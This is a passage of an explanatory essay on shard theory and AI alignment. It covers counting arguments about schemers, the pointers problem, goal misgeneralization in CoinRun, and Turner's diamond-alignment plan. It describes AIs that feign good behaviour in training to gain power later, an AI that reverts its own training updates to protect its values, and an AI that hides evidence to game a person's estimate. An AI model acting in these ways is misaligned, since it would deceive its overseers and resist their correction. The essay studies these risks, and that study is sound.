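The fourth premise is the easiest to doubt, since an engineer could build a slot by hand, or training could create one because it was useful. Nora Belrose and Pope discussed the second possibility in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), a response to a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on *schemers*, AI systems that behave well during training in order to gain power later. The counting argument holds that training is more likely to produce a schemer than a system that behaves well sincerely, because a great many goals would lead to scheming and only a few specific goals would lead to sincere good behavior.

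Belrose and Pope's main reply is that the same reasoning would imply that neural networks never generalize. Among the functions that fit the training data, those that fail on all other inputs far outnumber those that succeed on them. Yet a network trained on 992 of the 100 million possible addition problems can learn to add numbers it has not seen. Counting possible outcomes therefore does little to predict which ones training will produce.

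They attack the goal slot because someone who admits that counting behaviours fails might still defend counting goals, if a goal is a separate part that training fills first and that then explains everything the system does. Belrose later described this section as an argument in the alternative, which readers who already reject the counting argument don't need.

Belrose and Pope argue that a goal slot would be inefficient, a point they take from Beren Millidge, a researcher on machine learning and neuroscience. A system that could pursue any goal equally well would have to keep information that is useless for its present goal, in case it was given another, and forgo shortcuts that work for only one task. A coffee robot with such a slot would have to know as much about hiding or smashing cups as about filling them. Training a whole network for one task generally works better than assembling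 it from reusable modules, so Belrose and Pope do not expect ordinary training to separate the goal from the machinery that pursues it.

This is a good reason to doubt a complete separation, but its strength depends on how narrow the training is. A robot that must carry out a thousand different instructions can use general knowledge and some representation of its current instruction, as the goal-conditioned policies in Murphy's survey do. One reader replied that networks would develop general-purpose search for the same reason they generalize at all, which is that one procedure that works for many goals is more compact than many separate ones. Neither side measured whether a slot for the current goal would add more complexity than the shared procedure saves.

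Belrose and Pope also argue that a goal inside a system need not determine what the system does. They imagine hospital software that asks a language model for *N* plans for an operation, uses a second network to estimate each plan's odds of leading to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest odds. With a very large *N*, it would pick plans that happen to fool the second network, such as having staff clean the operating room forever and never operate, rather than start blackmailing administrators to prevent lawsuits. The example shows that a system with an explicit objective may not pursue it coherently. But this software only chooses among plans that another system proposes, so the example is weaker evidence about a planner that can work out new ways to lower the estimated odds.

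The 2024 essay goes further than the 2022 one in its view of goals. Belrose and Pope defend *goal reductionism*, the view that talk of a system's goals is just a way of classifying its behaviour, against *goal realism*, which treats goals as fundamental causes of that behaviour. But the juice-shard of 2022 is a real set of computations inside the baby, and it explains her behaviour, so one can reject the goal slot and still be a realist about shards.

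Belrose and Pope hold that a system which behaves well in every situation it is likely to meet is aimed at the right things in every practical sense. The robot that follows the blue jar and the one that cares about the grandfather's heart behave alike until somebody swaps the contents of the jars. A goal reductionist can use that case to tell them apart, but then has to count unlikely situations too.

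In the AXRP interview, Pope also doubted that any process could point an AI system at an arbitrarily chosen goal. He thinks that goals, to the extent they exist, are almost always products of a learning process, and he noted that GPT-4 does not have the goal of minimizing its prediction error, even though its training minimized that error. He held the view "not very strongly, but somewhat".

### The value-head objection

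Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, asked whether the juice story supports shards at all. He compared it with AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaZero. His version of such a system has an encoder *E*, which turns what the system perceives into an internal representation, and two parts that read this representation. The action decoder *D* proposes actions, and the value head *V* estimates how good the situation is:

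proposed action = *D*(*E*(*x*))  estimated value = *V*(*E*(*x*))

Training *D* and *E* on something close to prediction gives the system its knowledge and basic skills. Training *V* on sparse, built-in rewards then teaches it which situations are good. The baby would have learned from the same signals and reach for the same juice. Roger added that *V* would probably depend heavily on context, because neural networks usually do. He asked whether "shard" was only a description of such a network or a claim about what kind of network it is.

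Turner gave part of his answer to another reader, who had taken shards to be predictions of reward. He replied that past rewards shape shards, but most shards do not predict reward. Someone who has often enjoyed cake acquires a habit such as "if I see cake, be more likely to eat it", and the sight of cake triggers the habit without any prediction of reward. The reader then imagined a person whose mouth surgery has made cake taste bad. The cake-shard would still make her more likely to eat cake until enough bad-tasting slices had weakened it.

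This distinction is real but hard to test from behavior alone, because a value head that had learned from years of good cake might also keep giving cake a high score until new experience corrected it. To tell the two apart, one would have to look inside the person or network for a separate forecast of reward and check whether altering it changes the choice.

The value head also creates a problem for the claim that there is no goal slot. An engineer could keep the encoder *E* and replace *V* with a new head trained on different rewards. The system would then have the same knowledge but evaluate situations by a different standard. This makes the value head close to a goal slot, although the engineer would have to fill it by training rather than by writing a goal into it. Values would still be made out of existing concepts, because *V* can use only what *E* represents. But values and concepts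 would not need to develop in alternation, since the engineer could finish training *E* before *V* received its first reward. If brains or AI systems are built this way, the juice story supports a weaker form of "together" than Pope and Turner had in mind.

### Whether shards merge into one goal

An agent that begins with many contextual influences may not keep them. In the weighted sum above, the choice between juice and company depends on where the person is, because the activities *a*ᵢ change with the context. If they stopped changing, the sum would be an ordinary utility function, U = Σ *a*ᵢ × *b*ᵢ. With the activities fixed at their averages, 0.65 for juice and 0.55 for friendship, juice would score 6.5 and company 5.5 everywhere, so the person would leave the sofa for the fridge.

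An agent that can reflect has a reason to make its shards more consistent with one another. Someone who promises a friend an evening and then abandons the plan at the sight of the fridge wastes effort that both shards could have used. In a discussion of an agent that values dogs and diamonds, one participant asked why the two shards would not settle on an explicit utility function that represented both, so that they no longer conflicted. Another answered that the agent would mainly become consistent about the future it expected, and would not spend much computation on strange situations it never expected to meet.

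Thane Ruthenis, who broadly accepts the theory, thinks that adult humans are already partway towards a single planner. People can change their behaviour at once because of an argument, an ideology or a threat, too quickly for reinforcement to have built new shards. A captive in a dystopia could imitate whatever values his captors demanded while keeping his own. Ruthenis concludes that people have a general planner that tries to satisfy the weighted preferences of their shards. Many shards are only if-then habits, so the planner must first translate them into goals, and each can be translated in more than one way. A defender of shards raised the same difficulty by asking what it would mean to *maximize* a value such as working hard.

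A single goal could also win without any translation. Several shards that favour the same plan can control an agent's behaviour even if none is the strongest, just as three bids of 4 together beat one bid of 10. A shard that plans far ahead might also steer the agent away from situations that activate competing shards, like a dieter who avoids the sweets aisle. Lawrence Chan's summary of the theory includes among its main theses the claim that such goal-directed shards will seize power.

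Shard theorists allow that shards may merge. In 2022, Turner guessed that shards are pieces of an eventual utility function, which the agent would reach through a bargain among the shards it endorses. He expected this function to contain many values. He thought it extremely hard, and unnatural, to get an agent that ends up optimizing one simple quantity, such as the amount of diamond.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubted that anyone could foresee the terms of the bargain. In *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, he gives the example of a person who loudly enjoys mocking political opponents but feels slightly uneasy about it. The enjoyment is stronger now, but that doesn't show it will survive reflection. Turner replied that an agent with a strong diamond-shard would not adopt a utility function that produced no diamonds, since the shard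 would bid against it. That is a good answer if the agent predicts the consequences correctly and the shard is active when it decides, but a poor one if the agent adopts the function for some other reason and discovers the consequences later.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo complained that shard theorists were so keen to rebut the picture of a single utility maximizer that they neglected the most interesting question, how rational agents emerge from collections of shards. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, was kinder to the theory but also objected that it goes from rules as simple as "if a diamond is near, go to it" to shards that negotiate like rational agents, without describing what comes between. Turner pointed to one essay in which he had discussed the question, but agreed that a substantial gap remained. He had been trying to write out how planning with shards would work,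 but had stopped producing theory and turned to experiments.

A merger would restore the part of the older picture that worried Bensinger, although the agent's history of reward would still have built the final goal out of the agent's own concepts. Once the activities are fixed and the agent protects them, new evidence changes only its predictions. The agent could later understand a human value perfectly and still have no shard through which that understanding could change its aims. On this view, when an agent acquires a concept matters as much as whether it acquires it.

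### What the juice story leaves out

Pope and Turner chose juice because it is an easy case. They leave imitation, culture and moral reflection for later work. They also admit that they do not understand how someone comes to feel embarrassed about a drunken text message, since no circuit specified by the genome could detect one. When a reader asked how simple reward circuits could produce romantic jealousy, Turner said he did not know, but speculated that imitation or culture might first put the jealous thought into a person's head and reward could then strengthen it.

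This omission matters because a child who copies her parents can acquire a pattern of behaviour before any reward of her own has shaped it. Reflection is a similar problem. In the AXRP interview, Pope said that people regard some of their tendencies as values partly because others approve of those tendencies and partly because they themselves approve on reflection. Most people would accept a pill that made them better at one programming language than another, but would refuse one that stopped them from being good. The juice story explains how a tendency gets its strength, but not how a person comes to approve of one tendency and disown another.

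*shard theory is it true for humans*, a 2024 review from psychology and neuroscience, makes a related criticism. It likens the theory's emphasis on context to conditioning, in which an animal learns to associate a situation or an action with what follows, but objects that the theory leaves out top-down influences, which can make value learning less local. For example, an adult who learns from her dentist that juice is ruining her teeth may turn it down at home, at work and at parties, although she has never had a bad experience with juice in any of those settings.

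## The pointers problem of 2020 and the answer drawn from value formation

The family with the coffee robot would like it to look after the grandfather's health, which they can't observe directly. They see his colour, hear him on the stairs and read letters from the doctor, and they infer a condition that would explain all of it. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that nearly everything people value is inferred in this way. He thought it was hard even to say what it would mean for an AI to pursue such things, and he considered this the main conceptual obstacle to alignment.

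### Utility over things nobody observes

Wentworth models a person as an ideal decision-maker with a causal model of the world. The model is a network of variables *X*, with arrows running from causes to effects. The person picks the action *A* that maximizes

E[*u*(*X*) | do(*A*)]

Here *u* is the person's utility function, do(*A*) means that the person sets the action and lets the effects follow, and E is an average over whatever the person is unsure of. A few of the variables are observations, such as the light reaching the eye. Most, such as trees, cars and other people's moods, are *latent*, meaning that the person infers them and never observes them directly.

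The person does not have to learn the value of *u*, even afterwards. Someone who pays to have their name etched on a spacecraft that will leave the solar system wants the engravers to include it, even though they would never find out if it were left off. The person also does not have to compute all of *u*. If *u* is a sum of terms *f*ᵢ(*X*ᵢ) and a decision changes only *X*₃, the person only has to compare *f*₃(*X*₃) under each option. This is how someone can value the happiness of a stranger in Mumbai without ever thinking about that stranger.

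The *pointers problem* is to work out what it means for the latent variables in a person's model to correspond to things in the world, or in another mind's model, and which things, if any, they correspond to. Sometimes a variable corresponds to nothing. For example, a person may want ghosts to be happy, but no AI can arrange that if there are no ghosts. An AI that adopts the person's model also adopts its mistakes, but if the AI uses a better model of its own, the inputs to *u* may not exist in that model.

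Wentworth's main example is an AI that learns someone's values by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking for a ranking. In one world, there is a genocide in an obscure country. Unless the AI has already learned that the genocide matters, the pictures probably won't show it, and the person will rank that world as high as a peaceful one.

The error can be large. Suppose, for illustration, that a genocide has a utility of −100 and its absence 0. The person thinks that one world in ten contains a genocide, and that the press would publish pictures of the graves nine times out of ten. If the person sees the pictures, they estimate a utility of −100. If they see none, the probability of a genocide falls to 0.01/(0.01 + 0.9), or about 1.1%, and they estimate about −1.1. An AI that maximizes this estimate can therefore raise it by almost 99 points by keeping the pictures out of the papers,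 without preventing any deaths.

One remedy is to have the AI optimize what is really happening instead of the person's estimate of it, but someone must first work out what in the world the person's variable refers to. Another is to let people rank the AI's possible actions instead of pictures, which works only if they can predict what the actions will do. Premodern people could not have predicted the results of a plan involving genetic engineering, because their model of the world had no place for it. Observing people's behavior does not settle the matter either, because people act on their estimates, and their choices give no evidence of how much they value people whom those choices never affect.

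### Demski's variations

Wentworth took the problem's name from Abram Demski, another alignment researcher. In *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), Demski separated five difficulties that people had been discussing under that name.

| Demski's name for it | The difficulty |
|---|---|
| Amplified values | People cannot evaluate whole worlds, and it is unclear what evaluating them more accurately by human values would mean |
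| Compressed pointers | Nobody can write out human values in full, so a small amount of information has to direct the system to learn them |
| Identifiability | Many sets of values fit the same behaviour, and a preference for simple explanations does not exclude the wrong ones |
| Ontology mismatch | The AI's model may not contain the things people value |
| Wireheading and manipulation | An AI told to satisfy human values could change them into values that are easier to satisfy |

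An *ontology* is the set of things a model treats as existing. Demski reads Wentworth as mainly concerned with ontology mismatch, and illustrates it with depression. People talk about depression as one hidden condition, but many psychologists think it is a set of symptoms that reinforce one another. If an AI understood depression only as a set of symptoms, and people could not grasp that view, the AI should not settle for convincing them that it has cured depression. It would also do poor work if it adopted their cruder model.

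Demski doubts that the AI should simply look for the best translation between the two models, since even the best one may be bad. He would rather use people's own beliefs as the standard, meaning that people should have reason to think the AI's estimate tracks how depressed someone really is. They can believe this even when the estimate differs from their own, just as they might trust an eminent psychiatrist's judgment over their own.

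### The shard theorists' answer

Turner starts from the fact that people already care about latent variables, such as dogs, which they infer rather than observe directly. In *General alignment properties*, he compares people with AIXI, an idealized agent from the theory of intelligence that values only its observations as ends in themselves. Nobody wrote a pointer from human reward to dogs, and Turner argues elsewhere that the genome could not have located a concept the brain had not yet learned.

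The juice story explains how people could manage without one. Reward strengthened the baby's use of a concept she already had, so nobody had to say which pattern in her brain stands for juice. Turner, writing as TurnTrout, makes the same argument about an AI that learns to value diamonds. The AI's decisions would depend on its own concept of a diamond, so its trainers would not have to specify how pure a diamond must be or which arrangements of molecules count. He points out that some people presumably come to value diamonds even though their reward systems contain no such specification.

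A reader who replied to Demski from the standpoint of shard theory restated the whole task as training an AI whose thinking reliably develops into caring about people, in whatever form people take in its ontology, even if it has no concept of "people". Demski preferred to teach the system early that human values are what it is supposed to be learning, because a system that understood this would be harder to lead astray later. He was not optimistic about letting people argue over which values to instil directly.

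### Caring about one's own concept, and matching someone else's

Getting an agent to care about something in its own model is different from getting it to care about what another mind is thinking of. A critic of Wentworth's essay illustrated the difference with an alien who discusses happiness with us until both sides agree on what the word refers to, but who still does not care whether people are happy. A child who wants the ghosts in the attic to be happy does care, but an AI that wanted to help her would find nothing that corresponds to the ghosts.

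Shard theory explains how the baby comes to care about juice. Her concept of juice does not have to match anyone else's, because nobody else decided what she should want. If the theory is right, humans show that reinforcement can make an agent care about something outside its own head. They are much weaker evidence that a trainer can use reinforcement to make an agent care about what the trainer means. Children who adopt their parents' idea of honesty would be a closer parallel, but parents and children have similar brains and a common language.

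Someone asked Wentworth why training examples had to reward exactly the right thing, given that the human reward system hardly seems to do so. He replied that an AI's designers still have some final set of values in mind, and that the AI's values have to match those in every respect that matters.

To argue that the AI's concept of a diamond would match the human one, Turner relies on the *natural abstractions hypothesis*, which holds that very different learners will form many of the same concepts because they are learning about the same world. In an example from Wentworth's own essay, even an alien could notice that studying one tree tells it a good deal about other trees, so it would have a use for the concept of a tree. Turner would also train the AI on recordings of people going after diamonds because they want them, so that the human concept has already shaped the data. Both suggestions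 concern how the AI learns to predict and don't depend on how reward forms values. Someone could therefore accept everything shard theory says about reinforcement and still expect an AI's concepts to be unlike human ones.

Del Rivo (2024), in *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts*, leaves open whether an AI's ontology would contain the concept of a human being at all, and notes that an agent, like a person, may have more than one ontology. A reader of *Sharp left turn discourse*, a review of arguments about whether alignment will survive a jump in AI capabilities, is more hopeful because the best language models already seem to understand people at least as well as other people do.

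The AI may also still be able to learn a concept it lacks. In the talk *Alignment and Interpretability*, Been Kim compares the alignment problem to explaining the Korean word *jeong*, an affection between liking and love that is never romantic and takes time to grow. A foreigner has to learn a lot about Korean culture to understand it. If shard theory is right, rewarding a foreigner for *jeong* before they had the concept would strengthen decisions based on something else, probably liking.

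### A concept that fits only the training days

Health is a harder case than diamonds. Suppose the robot has watched the grandfather on thousands of ordinary days, and the closest concept in its model to the family's idea of his being well is a steady pulse with unbroken sleep. The family rewards the robot whenever he has had a good day.

| What happens | In training? | Family's judgement | Robot's nearest concept |
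|---|---|---|---|
| He drinks decaf and sleeps soundly | Yes | Well | Well |
| He drinks regular coffee and his heart races all night | Yes | Unwell | Unwell |
| He lies sedated from morning to night | No | Unwell | Well |
| He dances until three at his granddaughter's wedding | No | Well | Unwell |

The two concepts agree on every training day, so the robot gets the same rewards as it would if it had the family's concept. It may come to care about its own concept as an end in itself. It would then pass the tests with the swapped jars and the high shelf, but it would also try to keep him home from the wedding. This robot has no better concept that reward could have reinforced, unlike one that knows about his heart but has learned to follow the blue jar.

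Turner does not think that an agent's concept has to be correct in unusual cases. In his view, an AI with a diamond-shard would steer towards typical diamonds, and a future full of typical diamonds is good enough. That is reasonable while the robot's choices stay close to ordinary days, but a planner that looks for the best possible day will also consider unusual ones. If an ordinary good day scores 8 out of 10 for pulse and sleep and a sedated day scores 10, the robot has a reason to sedate him.

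Turner also argues that a reflective agent would not look for ways to fool its own concepts. Someone who values time with friends does not want a plan that merely gets a high rating as time with friends, because she can foresee that it would leave her daydreaming alone. This defence does not help the grandfather, since a sedated man with a steady pulse fits the robot's concept of being well, and sedating him would therefore not fool it.

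The family could add wedding days to the training. This would help if they thought of it in time and the robot could learn to tell excitement from illness.

### When the concept itself changes

An agent that keeps learning will revise the concepts its values depend on. Turner describes a variant of AIXI whose utility is the amount of diamond in the world. It measures this by looking for diamond's atomic structure in its fifty best hypotheses. If evidence leads it to adopt a physics without atoms, it finds no diamond in any hypothesis, every plan may score zero, and it stops pursuing diamonds. But physicists who learn quantum mechanics still care about their friends, and children who learn that animals are made of cells still care about animals. Turner concludes that people cope with such changes fairly well, and wants alignment researchers to find out why.

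Shard theory suggests a reason. Learning about cells adds detail to a child's concept of an animal, but the child and the shards that depend on the concept keep using it. Turner says the diamond concept in his imagined AI would have "job security". As long as using the concept leads the AI to reward, reward keeps strengthening that use, and stranger concepts that might have replaced the diamond concept get little reinforcement. Once the AI is clever enough, it will protect the concept deliberately.

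A reviewer of Wentworth's essay gave a formal version of this continuity. The agent keeps a simple model of the world, with a reward *r* defined on its states. Each more detailed hypothesis comes with a map ι (iota), which assigns every detailed state *s* to a state of the simple model:

value of *s* = *r*(ι(*s*))

For the child, ι would map each arrangement of cells to "the dog is happy" or "the dog is unhappy". The diamond-seeking AIXI had no such map for a physics without atoms. Other agents may have several possible maps that agree about everything the agent has seen but disagree elsewhere. The agent's earlier and later concepts could then differ, as the family's and the robot's did over the wedding. The reviewer noted that Wentworth's problem closely resembles the older problem of a single agent changing its own ontology, which De Blanc called an *ontological crisis*.

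Some concepts turn out to refer to nothing. Demski imagines someone who explains honesty, diligence and even not murdering relatives by the need to keep the ghosts of the ancestors happy. On learning that there are no ghosts, this person might keep the values and drop the explanation. They might instead drop every value they had explained that way, and live for pleasure, beauty and dancing. Or they might try to work out what they would have valued anyway. Demski argues that they would not trust their first reaction and would need philosophical help. The reader who had answered him using shard theory was not worried, because only a few of a person's shards take ghosts as an input. If those stop activating, the shards that protect the family go on bidding as before.

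This argument is convincing for quantum mechanics, which few people's values depend on. In another discussion, someone remarked that physics students don't change their taste in art or give up sex after an introductory course. The reply was that gaining or losing belief in an all-powerful and good creator can change a person's goals. Shard theorists could say that more shards depend on God than on quantum fields. To make that a prediction, they would have to identify the shards before the person lost their faith.

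The comparison with people also makes the problem look easier than it is for an AI in some respects. A physicist's old and new ideas of a friend belong to the same brain, and the friend still comes to dinner and still triggers reward. Turner raises a change that no human has gone through, in which an AI that believes it is a robot in a room discovers that it is a program running across a server farm. He leaves open what would now count as near if the AI had valued being near diamonds.

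*My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* considers the pessimistic extreme, in which human concepts have no faithful translation into an AI's ontology, perhaps because the translation would be too long to fit in the system. An AI that wanted to keep humans around would then care about its own concept of "humans", and would be willing to replace actual humans with something that used fewer resources. Optimists reply that human writing relates each concept to a vast number of others, so only one mapping onto a different ontology would fit all those relations well. Newtonian physics, for instance, is easy to find inside relativistic quantum theory as an approximation for large, slow objects.

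If the optimists are right, a capable AI could always find out what people mean by "health". But like Bensinger's genie, it might use this knowledge only to predict what people will say, unless reward had tied its decisions to that concept.

If the theory is right about how values form, it removes the part of Wentworth's problem that concerns an agent's own concepts, because the agent can come to care about something real without anyone writing a pointer to it. The rest of the problem remains, but whether the agent cares about what its trainers mean now depends on which concepts it has when the reward arrives and which cases the trainers reward. That is more tractable than Wentworth's original question because researchers can test a network's concept of health on weddings and sedatives before they reinforce any decision that uses it, although they can test it only on cases they think of.

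## October 2022: training for diamonds, and values attached to the wrong concept

An agent with no goal slot can still understand something without caring about it. This can happen if the agent learns the concept by prediction alone and reward never ties it to a decision, or if reward strengthens some other concept that was active on the same occasions.

### The blue jar in numbers

Suppose the coffee robot chooses between two jars every morning. During training, the decaf is always in the blue jar and the regular coffee always in the red one. The robot scores each jar:

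score = *w*₁ × decaf + *w*₂ × blue

Here "decaf" is 1 if the jar holds decaf and 0 otherwise, and "blue" works the same way for colour. The robot takes the decaf with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)), where *d* is the decaf jar's score minus the other jar's. Both weights start at 0, the step size is 0.5, and the family gives a reward of 1 for decaf and 0 for regular.

Every rewarded cup raises both weights by the same amount, because the jar the robot took was both decaf and blue and the other jar was neither. The first cup adds 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25 to each weight, which raises the chance of decaf from 50% to 62.2%. When each weight reaches 2, *d* is 4 and the robot takes the decaf 98.2% of the time.

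Then somebody swaps the contents of the jars. The red jar now scores 2 for holding decaf and the blue jar scores 2 for being blue, so the robot takes the decaf only half the time, even if it knows what is in each jar. More mornings with the decaf in the blue jar would not have prevented this, because they would have raised both weights equally.

The robot may also have learned from text that caffeine is dangerous for a man with the grandfather's heart condition. If that concept was never active when the robot chose a jar, its value in the sum was 0 every time, so its weight is still 0.

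The even split between contents and colour depends on the network representing both equally strongly. If it represents colour twice as strongly, so that "blue" is 2 for a blue jar, the colour weight grows twice as fast and each unit of that weight adds twice as much to the total, so colour contributes four times as much as contents. When the total reaches 4, contents contribute 0.8 and colour 3.2, and after a swap the robot takes the decaf only 8.3% of the time.

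The family can correct this by rewarding the robot on swapped mornings too. In the evenly split case, the first rewarded cup after a swap adds 0.25 to the weight on contents and subtracts 0.25 from the weight on colour, so the chance of decaf on swapped mornings rises to 62.2%. In a real network, features interact and share weights, so the outcome is harder to calculate.

### An agent that ran past the coin

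*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports a failure of this kind in trained networks. The researchers used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. They trained agents with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall.

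When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still got through the levels competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The researchers then trained other agents with the coin in a random place in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels made the agents much more likely to go for the coin.

*Goal misgeneralization* means that an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal there. To distinguish it from clumsiness, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path τ (tau) that the agent took:

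*p*_agent(τ) = Σ *p*(τ | *R*) × η(*R*)  *p*_device(τ) = Σ *p*(τ | *d*) × η(*d*)

The first explanation is that the agent was pursuing some reward function *R*, and the second is that it was following some fixed rule *d* without a goal. η (eta) is how plausible each *R* or *d* was beforehand. An agent has misgeneralized its goal if it earns little reward and the first explanation fits better on average. In a small grid world, an agent that headed for the goal's old location had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed under this test, and one that mostly wandered had a probability under 7%. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

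The agents' policy and value function learned different substitutes for the coin. In a test on 950 images, the value function's forecast of reward was much higher near the end of a level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The policy ran through the wall all 114 times it reached it, although the value function's forecast was highest just in front of it. This fits Turner's view that the influences in a policy need not be forecasts of reward. However, PPO uses the value function only to help train the policy. A system that chose its actions by such forecasts might have stopped at the wall.

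An experiment by Langosco and colleagues is similar to the case of the jar that is more strongly blue than decaf. They trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Pursuing yellow and pursuing lines had earned the same reward in training, so something in the network or the training method must have favoured colour.

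In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment, confirmed the effect, and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. But in a maze with cheese near one corner, Langosco and colleagues' agents relied on the cheese's location until it had appeared over quite a large area.

*CoinRun* (2023) shows how misleading a success rate can be. An agent that runs to the end of a level will often hit a coin by accident. The standard agent collected the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent, and the difference could easily come from the standard agent's skill at avoiding lava and monsters.

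CoinRun is a clear case of a value attached to the wrong concept. It is doubtful that the agent knew about the coin without caring about it, because nobody showed that it had a concept of a coin separate from the end of the level, and its training never required one.

### Turner's plan for diamonds

Turner considered videos of the CoinRun experiments weak to moderate evidence for shard theory. In October 2022, in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, he described how trainers might attach an AI's values to the right concept, in this case diamonds. He chose diamonds so that he wouldn't have to say what people want. An AI that kills everyone and then makes a great many diamonds counts as a success in his story, because his only question is whether training can produce a chosen value that lasts. He says he made up many of the details and doesn't expect people to build advanced AI this way.

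The AI in the story first learns to predict a large body of data, then learns to control a robot by imitating people. Both sets of data contain extra material about diamonds, so the AI should already have a concept of a diamond when the rewards begin.

Its trainers then reward it for approaching a diamond. Since the AI can already recognize one, Turner expects the rule "if there is a diamond, go to it" to require a small change to the network, which makes the updates likely to produce it. The same updates could strengthen a rule about gems or shiny things. To prevent this, the trainers replace the diamond with other objects and penalize the AI for approaching them. The table compares four rules the AI might have learned.

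| Object in front of the AI | Reward for approaching | "Go to diamonds" | "Go to gems" | "Go to shiny things" | "Go to objects" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Positive | Goes | Goes | Goes | Goes |
| Sapphire | Negative | Stays | Goes | Goes | Goes |
| Shiny white object, not a gem | Negative | Stays | Stays | Goes | Goes |
| Five chairs | Negative | Stays | Stays | Stays | Goes |

Only the rule about diamonds avoids every penalty. The trainers could also look inside the network and choose scenes in which no other active feature predicts the reward. Charles Foster suggested putting a label reading "diamond" under the stone, so that the concept is more active when the reward arrives. In the jar example, this would be like making the robot represent "decaf" more strongly than "blue". Turner imagines 50 to 1,000 of these trials, before the AI knows about its training and can fake a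 liking for diamonds to protect some other value.

Next the trainers offer the AI gambles. It can take two diamonds for certain, which brings a negative reward, or a 50% chance of five diamonds, which brings a positive reward. The gamble yields 2.5 diamonds on average, so the rewards strengthen a preference for more diamonds. Turner accepts that this training may also make the AI care somewhat about reward.

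The tasks then become harder, from simulated chess to difficult mazes, and each ends with the AI beside a diamond, receiving a reward. If the AI expects a diamond at the end of every task, its diamond-shard is active in all of them, so Turner expects this shard to become the strongest. He also expects the AI to acquire shards for gaining power and playing games, and a weak one for human approval.

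In the last stage, the AI learns to predict its own behaviour. Turner gives the example of someone who wants pretzels only when they are near the bag and, not knowing this about themselves, wrongly predicts that they will walk past it. An AI that understands how training changes it can foresee that further training might strengthen its power-shard at the expense of its diamond-shard, so the diamond-shard bids against that. The AI could test each update on a copy of itself and go back to an earlier version if its values had drifted. Turner thinks this would be easier for the AI than alignment is for people, because it could read and edit its own weights. Eventually its shards settle on a single utility function dominated by diamonds.

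### Whether the diamond-shard would form

One reader of Turner's essay considered trainers' mistakes a fatal flaw. Suppose that in 10 of 1,000 trials the trainers mistake glass for a diamond and reward the AI for approaching it. The rule "go to diamonds" then fits 990 of the rewards, while "go to whatever the trainers take for a diamond" fits all 1,000. The reader expected a shard's weight to grow exponentially with the number of rewards it predicts correctly. If each correct prediction doubled the weight, the ten mistakes would give the second rule 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as much weight as the first.

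Pope replied that the agent would probably end up with both shards, and perhaps with a preference for cut and polished stones. Turner denied that policy updates work like a contest between predictions. He said that the AI at this stage has a concept of a diamond but not of how its trainers label things, and he expected a few labelling mistakes to weaken the diamond-shard only slightly. The reader answered that the AI would only have to pick up a simple pattern in the mistakes, not understand the labelling.

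The jar robot's update rule adds to the weights rather than multiplying them, so ten mistakes in 1,000 trials would do little harm at first. But once a robot reliably gets the ordinary cases right, those cases hardly change it, and the mistakes make up a growing share of what it learns. Turner's reply is therefore more convincing for short training runs than for long ones.

Nate Soares doubted that the plan would produce an intelligent AI. He thought that training only on diamonds would produce a stupid robot that walks towards diamonds. He expected that tasks hard enough to make the AI think would also reward other things, such as understanding the world or using its memory efficiently, and that it would come to value those. Turner pointed out that his plan included hard tasks that each ended with a diamond, and said that he expected other shards to form as well.

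Soares also expected the AI to acquire goals about glittering things, stones cut in a certain style, or being near diamonds. Turner asked why these would replace the diamond-shard rather than exist beside it. He agreed, though, that the diamond-shard might not form properly, and called that one of the main ways he expected his plan to fail.

The worry that the AI might value being near diamonds, rather than making them, is serious because the plan doesn't reward making them. The reader who had raised the trainers' mistakes suggested that the AI might only want many diamonds around it, and might even dislike diamonds far away. Turner was willing to add diamond-making to the tasks but doubted it was necessary. He pointed out that he would like people to build Dyson swarms, arrays of solar collectors around a star, although nobody has rewarded him for making one. The comparison is weak because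 such a project could appeal to many of a person's other values.

### Whether it would last

Soares's other main objection was that he saw no reason to think an AI would settle on diamonds after reflecting on its values. Most people could not bring themselves to kill 100,000 people one after another, but some could drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this inconsistency might decide to care more about people they cannot see, or less about people they can. An AI would face many such choices among its shards.

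Turner expected the diamond-shard to bid against a future without diamonds. He added that a shard is at risk mainly when it directly opposes stronger ones, as a dislike of outsiders opposes kindness. A shard for making diamonds and a shard for gaining power would mostly compete for materials and energy, which they could divide. He still considered Soares's objection a legitimate worry.

The plan also depends on early learning having a lasting influence. Another reader doubted that this holds for very large networks, in which each update changes the weights so little that training might strengthen every useful shard instead of building on the first. The reader acknowledged that larger networks also train on more data, which could make up for the smaller changes. Turner replied that an agent learns only from what it tries, which depends on what it has already learned.

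Soares finally objected that Turner had answered the wrong question. Soares's institute had posed the diamond problem to test whether anyone could reliably aim a mind at one simple target, and building an AI that makes a decent number of diamonds among other pursuits would not pass that test. Turner said that he had never claimed to solve that problem and thought it was a bad one to start from.

Thomas Kwa considered a wider range of problems in *Failure modes in a shard theory alignment plan* (2022), which grew out of a session with David Udell to list every difficulty they could think of. In the plan they examined, researchers measure how rewards shape behaviour in present-day models, then use the results to give a powerful model shards for *corrigibility*, a willingness to let people modify it, and scale the model up. Among other things, the plan requires that the relation between rewards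 and shards is not too complicated to understand, that it also holds for stronger models, and that researchers can tell whether a model has the shards they want or is only acting as if it does.

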